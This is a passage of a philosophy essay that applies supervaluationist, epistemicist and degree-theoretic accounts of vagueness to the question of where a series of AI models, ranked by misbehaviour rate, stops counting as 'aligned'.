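The sorites argument about the series has 1,000 conditional premises. The premise "if M60 is aligned, then M61 is aligned" is false on a cut-off of 61, where M60 is aligned and M61 is not, and true on the other 189. Each of the 190 premises covering the steps from M10 up to M200 is likewise false on exactly one cut-off, so these premises are neither true nor false. The other 810 are supertrue. The argument is valid, but it doesn't establish that M1000 is aligned, because not all its premises are true.

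No single premise is superfalse, but the claim that they all hold is, because each cut-off makes one of them false. It follows that some model is the last aligned one, though which model that is depends on the cut-off.

Fine suggested two reasons why people believe every step anyway. First, any number named as the exception looks arbitrary, as does the number of straws that breaks a camel's back, though vagueness isn't the reason in that case. Second, the exception shifts from one precisification to another, so a person who checks the steps one at a time never finds one that is definitely false.

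Many philosophers find it hard to accept that a "some" statement can be true when no instance of it is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a worry about the honesty of supervaluationists, who assert that somebody was a child on one day and not on the next, and then, when pressed, deny that childhood has a sharp threshold. Supervaluationists reply that "definitely, some model is the last aligned one" is easy to confuse with "some model is definitely the last aligned one". They accept the first claim and reject the second, and only the second would give "aligned" a sharp boundary. People accept similar claims elsewhere, such as that a shop can owe a customer a laptop from its stock without owing her any particular laptop.

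This reply shows that the position is consistent, but it doesn't fully capture what people mean when they deny that there is a last aligned model, because they seem to be denying exactly what supervaluationists assert. Incurvati and Schlöder (2021), in *Meta-inferences and Supervaluationism*, come closer by distinguishing a refusal to assert something from an assertion that it is false. A competent speaker refuses to say, of any two neighbouring models, that the first is aligned and the second isn't. But she needn't assert that if the first is aligned, so is the second, and the sorites argument depends on that assertion. Weatherson (2003), in *Review of “Theories of Vagueness”*, called Rosanna Keefe's work the first book-length defence of supervaluationism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she grants that such results are counterintuitive but accepts them because the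 theory does better overall than its rivals.

A related objection starts from the platitude that "M60 is aligned" is true if and only if M60 is aligned. Since M60 either is or isn't aligned, the platitude seems to imply that either "M60 is aligned" or "M60 is not aligned" is true, which would leave no gap. Fine answered by distinguishing two notions of truth. The platitude holds for the first, which is exactly as vague as the statement it applies to. The second, which he took to be the ordinary notion, is definite truth, and the platitude fails for it in borderline cases. On a cut-off of 100, for instance, M60 is aligned, but "M60 is aligned" is not definitely true. This preserves the gap but gives up something most people would have thought obvious about the ordinary word "true".

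### Reasoning with "definitely"

Without the word "definitely", an argument is valid for a supervaluationist exactly when it is valid in classical logic. With it, as Cobreros (2011), in *Supervaluationism and Classical Logic*, points out, some classical patterns of inference have counterexamples. One is contraposition, the rule that if B follows from A, then "not A" follows from "not B". The counterexample takes three steps:

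1. If "M60 is aligned" were supertrue, "M60 is definitely aligned" would be supertrue too. For a supervaluationist, who wants valid arguments to preserve supertruth, the second therefore follows from the first.
2. By contraposition, "M60 is not aligned" would follow from "M60 is not definitely aligned".
3. But "M60 is not definitely aligned" is supertrue, while "M60 is not aligned" is false on every cut-off from 61 to 200.

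It is good that this inference fails, because an auditor who can't call M60 definitely aligned shouldn't conclude that it isn't aligned. Any theory that allows borderline cases has to block the inference at some step. But proof by contradiction and proof by cases can fail in similar ways, and people use these rules all the time without checking for exceptions.

Keefe replied that the failures arise only with "definitely" and similar devices, and she proposed weaker rules. In her version of contraposition, if B follows from A, then "not B" implies only that A is not definitely the case. Incurvati and Schlöder show that her rules are too weak, because they don't allow the step from "p, or definitely q" to "definitely q, or p", which only swaps the halves. Their own system keeps contraposition but forbids it where the reasoning from A to B relied on a step from a statement to its "definitely"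 version.

Delia Graff Fara found a failure that doesn't involve "definitely". *Supervaluationism and good reasoning* (Williamson 2018) develops her argument, which is about people's heights but also applies to the models. Suppose someone argues from "Mj is aligned and Mk is not" to "k is more than one greater than j". This argument preserves supertruth, because the last definitely aligned model is M10 and the first that is definitely not aligned is M200. Contraposition turns it into an argument from "Mj is aligned and k is at most one greater than j" to "Mk is aligned". This is a step of the sorites argument, and it leads from M10, which is clearly aligned, to M11, which is not clearly aligned.

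A supervaluationist could object that the first argument is not purely logical, since it depends on how wide the borderline region is. Williamson answers that people rarely care whether an argument is purely logical, and readily infer that a woman lives in France because she lives in Paris. He also thinks that most people would reject the first argument rather than accept it and refuse to contrapose it, which suggests that they don't ordinarily aim to preserve supertruth. He seems to be right about how people reason, but this is a weaker objection to the classification of M5, M60 and M400, which depends only on the definition of supertruth. An evaluator who accepts that classification can avoid the mistakes by remembering that "suppose M60 is aligned" is a weaker assumption than "suppose M60 is definitely aligned".

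Fine no longer holds the supervaluationist view. In a later paper, he proposes that vagueness concerns a range of cases, not a single case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his 2020 work as a challenge to the possibility of a borderline case.

### Which cut-offs are acceptable?

If the acceptable cut-offs are exactly 11 to 200, then "definitely aligned" applies to M10 but not to M11. Someone who doubted that one lapse could separate the aligned models from the rest has no reason to believe that one lapse separates the definitely aligned models from the rest. The account seems to have replaced one implausible boundary with two, one between M10 and M11 and another between M199 and M200.

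Fine responded by applying the same method again. "Acceptable" is itself vague, so there are several acceptable ways of fixing the range. Suppose the range starts at 9 on one of them and at 13 on another. On the first, M10 is borderline, because it is not aligned under the cut-offs 9 and 10. On the second, M10 is definitely aligned. So "M10 is definitely aligned" is neither true nor false, and M10 is a borderline case of a definitely aligned model. The starting points 9 and 13 are no more exact than 11 was, so there may be a third level, and a fourth. Fine saw no natural place to stop, although he thought people's intuitions run out after the second or third level.

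Some philosophers deny that these higher levels exist, partly because nobody talks about borderline borderline cases. Defenders answer that people also avoid saying "a million million million", which is confusing but meaningful.

Graff Fara argued that the higher levels lead to a contradiction. Supervaluationists explain the lack of a visible boundary by the gap between the definitely aligned models and those that are definitely not aligned. If "definitely aligned" has no visible boundary either, they need a gap there too, and so on for every further "definitely". Now start from the bad end of the series:

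1. M1000 is not aligned, so it is definitely not aligned.
2. Because there is a gap, its neighbour M999 is not definitely aligned.
3. So M999 is definitely not definitely aligned, and because there is a gap at this level too, M998 is not definitely definitely aligned.
4. After 1,000 such moves, M0 is not "definitely definitely … aligned", with a thousand "definitely"s.

But M0 is aligned, so it is definitely aligned, so it is definitely definitely aligned, and so on up to a thousand repetitions of "definitely". This contradicts the last step.

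Cobreros and others avoid the contradiction by giving up the inference from a statement to its "definitely" version. Incurvati and Schlöder think this gives up too much, since anyone willing to assert that a model is aligned should be willing to assert that it is definitely aligned. They keep the inference and reject the principles that require a gap at every level, just as supervaluationists reject the claim that every step of the original argument holds. Treating all levels alike seems better than stopping at an arbitrary one. But anyone who already disliked the claim that there is a last aligned model, though no particular model is the last, will now find a similar claim at every level.

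### What a verdict should contain

An evaluator who accepts this account can report that M5 is aligned and that M400 is not. She should not report either verdict for M60. She should instead give the range of acceptable cut-offs, roughly 11 to 200, and say that M60 is aligned on cut-offs of 61 or more and not aligned on cut-offs of 60 or less. She should include the word "roughly" because the ends of the range are vague too. She should also distinguish this verdict from "we don't know yet", which more test runs might resolve.

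M60 is aligned on 140 of the 190 cut-offs, but that majority doesn't justify calling it aligned, because it depends on how she spaces the cut-offs. If she instead considers 11, 22, 44, 88 and 176, each double the last, M60 is aligned on only two of the five.

Majority verdicts can also contradict one another, as *Supervaluationism about vagueness and indeterminacy* points out. On the full list of 190 cut-offs, M60 is aligned on 140 and M140 is not aligned on 130, so each claim is true on a majority. Both are true together only on the 80 cut-offs from 61 to 140, so the claim that M60 is aligned and M140 isn't is false on a majority. Requiring a larger majority doesn't solve the problem. Every premise of the sorites argument is true on at least 189 of the 190 cut-offs, so an evaluator who accepted whatever is true on at least 99% of them would have to accept every premise while rejecting the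 conclusion.

The same paper proves that unanimity is the only rule that meets five conditions:

- The rule gives a result for any combination of classical verdicts.
- It accepts whatever follows from the statements it accepts.
- It adopts the shared view when all the precisifications agree about everything.
- It judges each statement only by the precisifications' verdicts on that statement.
- It lets every precisification make a difference in some situation.

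A rule that always followed one privileged cut-off would meet the first four conditions and fail the last.

Sometimes an evaluator still has to pass or fail M60. The meaning of "aligned" doesn't determine which, so her report should present the result as her decision. The penumbral connections still limit what she can decide. If she passes M60, she can't fail M50, even though M50 is also a borderline case.

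## The epistemicist account, with one cut-off that nobody can know

Supervaluationists accept that some model is the last aligned one but deny that this is true of any particular model. Epistemicists think that one particular model is the last, and that nobody can know which. The philosopher Timothy Williamson defended this view at length in his 1994 book *Vagueness*. If the cut-off is 61, then M60 is aligned and M61 is not, and anyone who calls M61 aligned is mistaken, though nobody can ever prove it.

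Williamson (2016) gives the example of a local council that charges someone with dumping a heap of sand in a public place. If he denies that it was a heap, a large fine may depend on what "heap" means. An epistemicist holds that the sand either was or wasn't a heap, even if neither side can ever show which.

### The argument from bivalence

Bivalence is the principle that every statement is either true or false. Williamson argues that denying it for "M60 is aligned" leads to a contradiction. He relies on two platitudes: the statement is true if and only if M60 is aligned, and false if and only if M60 is not aligned.

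1. Suppose "M60 is aligned" is neither true nor false.
2. It isn't true, so by the first platitude M60 is not aligned.
3. It isn't false, so by the second platitude it is not the case that M60 is not aligned.
4. Steps 2 and 3 contradict each other, so the supposition is wrong.

Wright (1995) observes in *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness* that this reasoning would make the notion of a borderline case incoherent if a borderline case had to fall in a gap between truth and falsity. Williamson keeps the notion but treats borderline cases as cases of unavoidable ignorance.

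A supervaluationist will reject the platitudes, as Fine did for definite truth. Williamson replies that M60's being aligned is enough to make "M60 is aligned" true, and that anyone who wants more should explain what is missing. Pelletier and Stainton (2003), in *On ‘The Denial of Bivalence Is Absurd’*, examined the argument's logic and found it inadequate. The argument seems unlikely to convert anyone, since it works only for a notion of truth that obeys the platitudes, and the two sides disagree about that notion.

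Williamson argues more broadly that classical logic is simpler, more powerful and more successful than its rivals. An epistemicist can use contraposition and proof by cases without exceptions, even in arguments that contain "definitely". Epistemicism also gives a simple diagnosis of the sorites argument, which is that one premise is false. If the cut-off is 61, the false premise is "if M60 is aligned, so is M61", and the other 999 are true.

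Epistemicism's rivals also have hidden boundaries. MacFarlane (2019), in *How to Resist Epistemicism*, thinks this is why epistemicism is so hard to resist, although he rejects it. Supervaluationism has a boundary where the definitely aligned models end, and theories on which truth comes in degrees have one between degree 1 and everything lower. Defenders of these theories also have to explain why nobody can find the boundaries, so they might as well keep bivalence.

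Some ignorance is hard to avoid on any of these views. M60 is aligned or it isn't. Nobody knows that it is, and nobody knows that it isn't. Either way, there is something about M60 that nobody knows. Supervaluationists accept these premises, so they should accept the conclusion, but they don't accept that one number is the cut-off.

### Why nobody can find it

Williamson explains this ignorance by claiming that a person knows something only if she couldn't easily have been wrong about it. Suppose the cut-off is 61 and a judge correctly says that M60 is aligned. The cut-off depends on how a large number of people use the word, and if a few of them had been slightly stricter, it would have been 60. The judge wouldn't have noticed the difference, so she would still have said that M60 is aligned, and she would have been wrong. Her judgement is therefore true by luck, and she doesn't know that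 M60 is aligned.

Her sentence could also have been false if M60 had gone wrong in 61 runs. In *Reply to Yli-Vakkuri*, Williamson distinguishes this kind of error, where the object is different, from a second kind, where the object is the same but people use the word slightly differently, so the sentence makes a slightly different claim. He traces the ignorance in standard borderline cases to the second kind. More test runs therefore wouldn't help the judge, because they would only show how often M60 misbehaves, which she already knows.

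The resulting principle, called a margin for error, is that if somebody knows that Mk is aligned, then the next model in the series is aligned too. The width of the margin depends on how easily usage could have been different. If usage could easily have put the cut-off anywhere from 11 to 200, the borderline region is the same as on the supervaluationist account, but it contains a cut-off that nobody can know.

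| Models, if the cut-off is 61 | Aligned? | Can anyone know? |
|---|---|---|
| M0 to M10 | Yes | Yes |
| M11 to M60 | Yes | No |
| M61 to M199 | No | No |
| M200 to M1000 | No | Yes |

A careful judge who says only what she knows will stop calling models aligned at M10, long before the cut-off, and won't start calling them not aligned until M200. The principle also helps explain why the sorites premises are tempting. "If somebody knows that M60 is aligned, then M61 is aligned" is true, and so is the same claim about every other adjacent pair. People can easily drop the words "somebody knows that", which leaves a premise that is false for one pair.

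Epistemicists explain higher-order vagueness in the same way. What a judge can know also depends on usage, so she may know that M10 is aligned without being in a position to know that she knows it.

Mahtani (2008), in *Williamson on inexact knowledge*, objects that the argument for such principles fails when the relevant quantity is the same in all close cases. If the cut-off were 61 in every situation that could easily have arisen, the judge who called M60 aligned could not easily have been wrong, and her ignorance would need another explanation. So Williamson's account requires an exact cut-off that could easily have been different.

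### Could usage pick out one number?

Most people who dislike epistemicism do so because they can't see how ordinary talk could fix such a line. Jackman (2004), in *Temporal Externalism and Epistemic Theories of Vagueness*, asks how the use of "bald" could make it apply to someone with 342 hairs averaging 5.0001 millimetres in length but not to someone whose 342 hairs average 5.0002. He argues that even a person who had all the facts about usage couldn't begin to imagine why they should settle on one boundary.

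Williamson replies that meaning depends on use in ways nobody can fully trace. There can be no difference in meaning without some difference in use, but there is no formula for getting from use to meaning, and rival theories don't have one either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that he compares this to long-term weather forecasting, where the flap of a butterfly's wings may lead to a tornado that nobody could have predicted.

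Rosanna Keefe answered that this kind of dependence is too weak. A rule that identical exam scripts must get the same mark doesn't fix the pass mark. The weather comparison has a similar problem. Meteorologists know the physical laws that determine how today's weather develops into tomorrow's, even when they can't do the calculation, but nobody has proposed a law that gets from people's uses of "aligned" to the number 61.

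Williamson also replies that falsity is the default, so "M60 is aligned" is false if nothing makes it true. This rule produces a cut-off that nobody had to draw, but perhaps in the wrong place. If usage settles that M0 to M10 are aligned and leaves M11 to M199 open, the rule puts the cut-off at M11, at the strict end of the range. Williamson can say that nobody knows where usage stops settling which models are aligned. That keeps the cut-off unknown, but it assumes that usage stops settling this at an exact point, which his critics doubt.

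Epistemicism is harder to believe about "aligned" than about "bald", because the AI sense of "aligned" is newer, fewer people use it, and they use it in at least three different ways. Jackman illustrates the problem with two invented words. If someone casually coins "bink" for a shade of pink common on houses in Bermuda, an epistemicist seems committed to saying that she immediately gave the word perfectly precise boundaries. And if a supreme court introduces "brownrate" to mean "with all deliberate speed", intending later cases to fill in the meaning, epistemicism seems to imply that the court can't leave the meaning open. Scott Soames defends the opposite view in *Possibility of Partial* (2023), arguing that the stipulation introducing a word can leave it only partially defined. Definitions of alignment that rely on words like "reliably" seem much closer to "brownrate" than to "bald".

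An epistemicist can point out that the argument from bivalence doesn't depend on a word's age. If it works for "bald", it works for "bink" on the day the word is coined. The newness of "aligned" even supports one half of the theory, because the usage of a new and disputed word could very easily have been different, as the margin for error requires. But it weakens the other half, which says we can't find the cut-off because there is too much usage to survey. Much of the usage of "aligned" is in papers and company reports that a patient person could read, and she would find disagreement there, so there is less hidden complexity that could fix a cut-off.

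Jackman suggests that epistemicists let later usage help fix what people mean now. In 1650, nobody could tell gold from platinum. By the time large amounts of platinum turned up in the eighteenth century, chemists could tell them apart, so people now say that a platinum ring was never gold. If the platinum had turned up sooner, he thinks, "gold" would have covered both metals, and the same ring would have been gold all along. Likewise, if researchers eventually agree that an aligned model must have fewer than 50 lapses in 10,000 runs, M60 was never aligned. Nobody can know today whether M60 is aligned, because the usage that would settle it hasn't happened yet.

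M60 seems to have no status if speakers never settle the question. Jackman replies that speakers are committed to making their words precise someday, even if they never do. This is easier to accept for a technical term than for "bald", because standards bodies do refine technical terms. But a new cut-off of 50 could just as well give the old word a new meaning. Chemistry makes one refinement of "gold" the right one, and nothing comparable is known for "aligned".

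MacFarlane's own objection is that speakers intend their listeners to recognize what they mean, and a hidden threshold can't be part of that. Given eleven apples from 52 to 92 millimetres across, a speaker can correctly ask for "the large apple", meaning the biggest, or for "a few of the large apples". She rarely has an exact size in mind, so a hidden threshold can't be what she is trying to convey. MacFarlane thinks that speakers coordinate on constraints instead. If one evaluator calls M40 aligned and her colleague goes along with it, the two now count every model up to M40 as aligned, and there is no further fact about a threshold for them to be ignorant of. He concedes that a hidden threshold would not be a problem if it belonged to the word itself, since people can talk about the height of the Empire State Building without knowing it. The objection applies when the standard varies with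 speakers' purposes, as it does for "aligned".

### A line found by a machine

Kerr and Scharp (2022) attack the claim that the line is unknowable. In 1994 it was safe to assume that nobody could survey how a whole community uses a word. Companies such as Google and Facebook now gather huge amounts of data about what people say and do, and machine-learning programs process it. Williamson allowed that a being with greater cognitive powers than humans can imagine might know where the line is. Kerr and Scharp therefore take "nobody can know" to be a limit of technology.

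They find four obstacles to knowledge in Williamson's work: nobody can survey all the usage, it could easily have been different, nobody knows how it determines meaning, and some of it is mistaken. Mass data collection deals with the first. For the rest, they turn to linguists, who test theories of meaning mainly against speakers' judgements about what follows from what, what is contradictory and which expressions mean the same thing. People who mistake some windows for doors still agree that if Heather broke the window, the window broke, so their mistakes don't change what "window" means. Nor would the meaning change if a few speakers had classified a few things differently. If that is right, the cut-off doesn't shift easily, and the margin for error no longer explains why the judge doesn't know that M60 is aligned.

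Kerr and Scharp imagine an "Ultimate Dictionary" app. Someone points a phone at a wall, asks whether it is mauve, and learns that it is lavender. They also describe a plant that experts can't classify as an orchid or not, even though they know its genetics and biochemistry. A program trained on experts' earlier classifications identifies it as an orchid. The plant is no longer a borderline case, so "orchid" has become less vague. If the experts had only been missing a genetic test, they would have learned something about the plant from the test, and the word would have stayed as vague as before.

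They call the resulting view technological epistemicism: vagueness is ignorance of boundaries, but better technology can reduce it. They don't claim to know that it is true. They suspect that there are several kinds of vagueness, and that technology could remove only the kind that consists in ignorance. (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, connect epistemicism with a related hope, that AI systems can learn what people value.)

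The appeal to linguistics may prove too much. Speakers agree that if M60 is aligned, so is M50, but this is true for every cut-off from 11 to 200, so it doesn't help locate the cut-off. If usage matters less to meaning, there is also less to make the cut-off 61 rather than 62. A program trained to sort models into two groups would output a boundary whether or not one existed, because it was built to do so. Today's AI models also don't converge on one answer, and the three AI judges in Zhang and colleagues' study agreed only moderately.

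People might also refuse to believe the app. A speaker told that the wall is lavender could accept the answer, dismiss the technology, keep calling the wall mauve, or ask for a reason. Kerr and Scharp compare this to a hospital whose algorithm denies a patient treatment. The family won't accept "the algorithm said so" and will want a reason that applies to this patient. Kerr and Scharp therefore think people will come to know the boundaries of their words only if the programs can explain their answers. One existing method, SHAP, estimates how much each input contributed to an output. This could work well for a wall or an orchid. But the only difference it could identify between M60 and M61 is the sixty-first lapse, which nobody found to be a convincing reason in the first place.

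### Guessing, or keeping a distance

Suppose a regulator allows developers to call a model aligned only if it has fewer than 50 lapses in 10,000 runs. An epistemicist would say that she may be guessing where the real cut-off is. If models stop being aligned at 61 lapses, she has guessed wrong, and she will never find out that she is denying the label to eleven aligned models, those with 50 to 60 lapses (M50 to M60).

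Some philosophers doubt that such a guess makes sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Nicholas Smith, who denies that anyone can even guess that the threshold for baldness is the 400th hair. An epistemicist can reply that someone who bets against every cut-off from 11 to 200 must lose one of the bets, so she should give each cut-off some small probability. Equal probabilities would make M60 about 74% likely to be aligned, but they are as arbitrary as an even spacing of the cut-offs.

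The regulator may instead want a safety margin, so that she knows every model she passes is aligned. A limit of 50 is then too lenient, because nobody can know that M49 is aligned. She would need a limit of 11, which would reject the fifty aligned models from M11 to M60. More testing wouldn't reduce this margin, although it could reduce one meant to cover measurement error.

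## Degree theories, on which a model is aligned to some extent

If models stop being aligned at 61 lapses, "M60 is aligned" is true and "M61 is aligned" is false, although the two models behave almost identically. Degree theorists think the truth of such statements should change as gradually as the models do, so they give each statement a degree of truth from 0 (wholly false) to 1 (wholly true).

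Suppose that "Mk is aligned" is wholly true up to M10, wholly false from M200 on, and true to degree (200 − k)/190 in between. M60 then gets 140/190, or about 0.74, and M61 gets 139/190, or about 0.73. M105, halfway between M10 and M200, gets 0.5.

### Rates, scores and degrees of truth

A degree of truth is easily confused with a misbehaviour rate, which is how often a model goes wrong, or with an alignment score, which evaluators calculate from test results using a formula they choose. A simple benchmark, for example, might score each model by the percentage of runs in which it takes no unsanctioned action.

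| Model | Misbehaviour rate | Alignment score | Degree to which "this model is aligned" is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| M5 | 0.05% | 99.95 | 1 |
| M10 | 0.1% | 99.9 | 1 |
| M60 | 0.6% | 99.4 | 0.74 |
| M200 | 2% | 98 | 0 |
| M1000 | 10% | 90 | 0 |

M5 behaves better than M10, but "aligned" is completely true of both, just as "tall" is completely true of a man who is 200 cm and one who is 210 cm. So the degree of truth doesn't measure how aligned a model is. M200 is clearly not aligned, yet it scores 98 out of 100.

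A degree of truth isn't a probability either. Everyone knows M60's record, so 74% isn't the chance that it will turn out to be aligned. An epistemicist who gave every cut-off the same probability would also get 74%, but only because she spread probability evenly over the 190 steps, as the degree theorist did with degrees of truth.

The philosopher Nicholas Smith argues that a person's confidence in a statement should equal the degree of truth she expects it to have (see Williams's 2011 review, *Nicholas JJ Smith*). Suppose an evaluator thinks a model is equally likely to be M60, which is aligned to degree 0.74, or M200, which is aligned to degree 0. Her confidence that it is aligned should be halfway between the two, or about 0.37. A colleague who knows that a model is M130 should also have a confidence of 0.37, because that is the degree for M130. More testing would help the first evaluator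 find out which model she has, but it would not help her colleague, who already knows.

### The rules for "not", "and", "or" and "if"

Most degree theorists calculate the degree of a compound statement from the degrees of its parts. The Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz developed a standard set of rules for this in the 1920s. *The problem of artificial precision in theories of vagueness* (Marra, 2013) sets them out in full.

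| Form | Degree of truth | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Not A | 1 minus the degree of A | "M60 is not aligned": 0.26 |
| A and B | The lower of the two degrees | "M60 and M140 are both aligned": 0.32 |
| A or B | The higher of the two degrees | "M60 or M140 is aligned": 0.74 |
| If A, then B | 1 minus the drop from A to B, or 1 if there is no drop | "If M60 is aligned, so is M140": 0.58 |

If every statement has degree 0 or 1, these rules give the same results as ordinary logic.

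In the sorites argument, the premises from M0 to M10 are wholly true. From M10 to M200, the degree to which "Mk is aligned" is true drops by 1/190 with each model, so each premise "if Mk is aligned, so is the next model" is about 0.995 true. If A is true to at least degree d, and "if A, then B" falls short of full truth by s, modus ponens guarantees that B is true to at least degree d − s. "M11 is aligned" is thus guaranteed to be at least 189/190 true. After 50 steps, the guaranteed minimum for M60 is about 0.74. After 190 steps, the minimum for M200 is 0, so the argument does not guarantee that "M200 is aligned" is true to any degree above 0.

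This explains why the argument is persuasive. Nobody can find the bad premise because every premise is nearly true, and the error comes from ignoring a small loss at each of 190 steps. A short stretch of the argument introduces little error, since five steps from M10 lead only to M15, which is still 0.97 aligned.

The explanation doesn't depend on the formula. Suppose instead that the degree falls by the same amount each time the number of lapses doubles, still starting at 1 for M10 and reaching 0 at M200. M60 then gets only 0.40. The largest drop, between M10 and M11, is about 0.03, so every premise is still at least 0.96 true. Under any formula with the same endpoints, the drops between M10 and M200 add up to 1.

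Degree theorists disagree about whether the sorites argument is valid. It is valid if a valid argument only has to lead from wholly true premises to a wholly true conclusion, but this definition doesn't cover premises that are less than wholly true. Kenton Machina proposed in 1976 that a valid argument's conclusion is never less true than its least true premise. The sorites argument is then invalid, but so is modus ponens. For example, if "M105 is aligned" is 0.5 true and "if M105 is aligned, so is M162" is 0.7 true, the conclusion "M162 is aligned" can be only 0.2 true, which is less than either premise. The philosopher Dorothy Edgington complained that rejecting modus ponens leaves people "inferentially impotent in the presence of vagueness". It seems better to keep modus ponens and track how much truth is lost each time it is used.

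Keefe (2021), in *Prefaces, Sorites and Guides to Reasoning*, objects that the argument can be made very short. It needs only "M0 is aligned" and the principle "if any model is aligned, so is the next one". On the usual rule, a general statement is as true as its least true instance, so the principle is about 0.995 true. Two almost wholly true premises then lead to a false conclusion, so people apparently can't trust even short arguments. A degree theorist can reply that drawing the conclusion still requires applying the principle to one pair of models after another, and 190 of those applications each lose some truth. That seems right, but it means a reasoner has to keep track of how often she uses a premise as well as how true it is.

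### Contradictions that are partly true

Under the rules above, "M60 is aligned and M60 is not aligned" is 0.26 true, the lower of 0.74 and 0.26, although it looks simply false. The same contradiction about M105 is 0.5 true. "M60 is aligned or M60 is not aligned", which looks like a logical truth, is only 0.74 true.

A degree theorist might reply that people do talk this way. Asked whether it is raining, someone standing in a light drizzle may answer that it is and it isn't. But the rules don't preserve penumbral connections. They also make "M105 is aligned and M104 is not" about 0.49 true, and nobody would say that.

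Łukasiewicz's logic also has a second "and", called strong conjunction, which adds the two degrees and subtracts 1, stopping at 0. It makes both of these statements wholly false, but it also makes "M60 is aligned and M60 is aligned" only 0.47 true, even though the sentence just repeats one claim. Fermüller (2010), in a review of Smith's book that is also called *Vagueness and Degrees of Truth*, notes that logicians treat such rules as equally good candidates for different uses of "and". Having several rules is useful in a formal system, but a degree theorist still has to explain which "and" an evaluator means when she writes that a model is honest and harmless.

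Edgington avoids the problem by using a different rule for the degree of an "and" statement. She calls her degrees verities, and Walters explains in *Introduction to Conditionals, Paradox, and Probability* that they measure closeness to clear truth and behave like probabilities. The verity of "A and B" is the verity of A multiplied by the verity B would have if someone decided to count A as definitely true.

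Suppose someone decides to count M60 as aligned. Only the models from M61 to M199 are then still borderline, and M140's degree rises from 60/190 to 60/140, or about 0.43. "M60 and M140 are both aligned" therefore gets 0.74 times 0.43, which is 0.32, as before. "M60 is not aligned" and "M50 is not aligned" now both get 0, so multiplying makes "M60 is aligned and M60 is not aligned" and "M60 is aligned and M50 is not" wholly false. "M60 is aligned or M60 is not aligned" gets 1.

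In this series, a statement's verity equals the share of acceptable cut-offs on which it is true, if every cut-off counts equally. According to Keefe, Edgington suggested using such shares to help understand verities.

Edgington models her solution to the sorites on the preface paradox. A careful author believes every statement in her book, but writes in the preface that the book is bound to contain a mistake. This is reasonable, because small doubts about many statements add up to a large doubt about all of them together. The logician Ernest Adams proved that the improbability of a valid argument's conclusion can't exceed the sum of the improbabilities of its premises. Ten premises that each have a probability of 0.9 can therefore have a conclusion with a probability of 0. Edgington showed that the same holds for verities. Each sorites premise, written as "it is not the case that M60 is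 aligned and M61 isn't", has a verity 1/190 below 1, so 190 of these premises can have a conclusion that is wholly false.

The verity of "if A, then B" could instead be defined as the verity B would have if A counted as definitely true. "If M60 is aligned, so is M61" would then have a verity of 139/140, still nearly 1, but "if M198 is aligned, so is M199" would have only 0.5, and "if M199 is aligned, so is M200" would have 0. The last few premises would therefore have verities far below 1, though they seem as compelling as the rest.

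Keefe's main objection is that Edgington can't explain the appeal of the general principle by saying it is nearly true, because no way of drawing the line makes it true and its verity is therefore 0. Edgington replies that the argument with many separate premises is the basic one. But few people who accept the step from M147 to M148 have thought about those two models in particular. They accept it because they think one lapse in 10,000 runs is too small a difference to matter, and that is a reason to believe the general principle directly. So Keefe seems to be right. Edgington avoids partly true contradictions, but she needs a separate explanation of why a wholly false principle is so tempting.

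It is also unclear what a verity is. Edgington denies that verities are degrees of truth or that they replace ordinary truth and falsity. Nicholas Jones disputes this in *Verities and truth-values*, arguing that the ordinary account of truth and falsity conflicts with plausible principles about how it relates to her account of verities. Decock and Douven (2017) add that she doesn't say where verities come from or why they should behave like probabilities. They suggest that verities derive from how people's concepts relate to one another in a conceptual space.

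### Smith's principle of closeness

Smith (2008) bases his defense of degrees of truth on a definition of vagueness. Roughly, a word is vague if, whenever two things are very similar in the respects that matter for the word, applying it to each gives statements that are very similar in respect of truth. He calls this condition closeness. M60 and M61 are very similar in how often they misbehave, so "M60 is aligned" and "M61 is aligned" should be almost equally true. Tolerance requires the two statements to be exactly equally true, and this stronger requirement leads from M0 to M1000. Smith thinks people who accept closeness often act as if they accepted tolerance, because ignoring a tiny difference is usually harmless.

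If there are only two truth values, some neighbouring pair in the series must differ as much as possible in truth, which Smith calls the jolt problem. He thinks a third value such as "indeterminate" wouldn't help, because truth and falsity are so far apart that nothing can be very close to both. He claims that there must be a significant number of degrees, but doesn't claim to know how many.

Cobreros, Égré and colleagues (2022), in *Tolerance and degrees of truth*, reply that three values can be enough, depending on what the middle one means. If it means that speakers may call the model either aligned or not aligned, they can give the same answer for M10 and M11, since they must call M10 aligned and may call M11 aligned too. This works well for a single pair, but it gives M11 and M199 the same value, although almost everyone would be more willing to call M11 aligned. Cobreros and colleagues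 allow that speakers will call some borderline models aligned more often than others, but they doubt that each difference in frequency needs its own truth value.

An epistemicist will reject closeness, since she thinks the claim that a model is aligned can be true of one model and false of another that is almost identical. Fermüller answers that Smith made his definition the core of his own theory and didn't mean it to be neutral. That is fair, but it means closeness can't be independent evidence against epistemicism.

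Smith also tries to keep classical logic. He counts an argument as valid if its conclusion is at least 0.5 true whenever all its premises are more than 0.5 true. A contradiction is never more than 0.5 true, so any conclusion follows from one, as in classical logic. "A or not A" is always at least 0.5 true, so it counts as a logical truth. Every classically valid argument, including the sorites, is valid by this definition. But Smith has to give up Łukasiewicz's "if" and read "if A, then B" as "not A, or B". On that reading, "if M104 is aligned, so is M105" is only 0.5 true. The sorites is then valid but fails because some premises near the middle are not more than 0.5 true. Smith therefore can't say that those premises persuade people because they are nearly true.

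Williams also worries that, on Smith's account of belief, someone who knows that "M105 is aligned" is half true should be 0.5 confident that M105 both is and isn't aligned. That statement is a contradiction in Smith's logic, and people are normally supposed to reject contradictions completely. Smith's position is consistent, but his logic doesn't guide belief in the usual way. For anyone who finds this hard to accept, Williams recommends degrees based on shares of precisifications, which give the contradiction a degree of 0.

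### Why 0.74, and in what order?

Degree theorists began by complaining that nothing could make 61 the cut-off. It seems equally hard to say what could make "M60 is aligned" true to degree 0.74 rather than 0.73. The philosopher Susan Haack called this artificial precision in 1979, and Keefe later asked what could settle that her coat is red to degree 0.322 rather than 0.321. Smith accepts that this is a genuine objection. It is especially serious for "aligned" because the straight-line and doubling formulas agree about all the clear cases, yet the first makes "M60 is aligned" more true than false and the second makes it more false than true.

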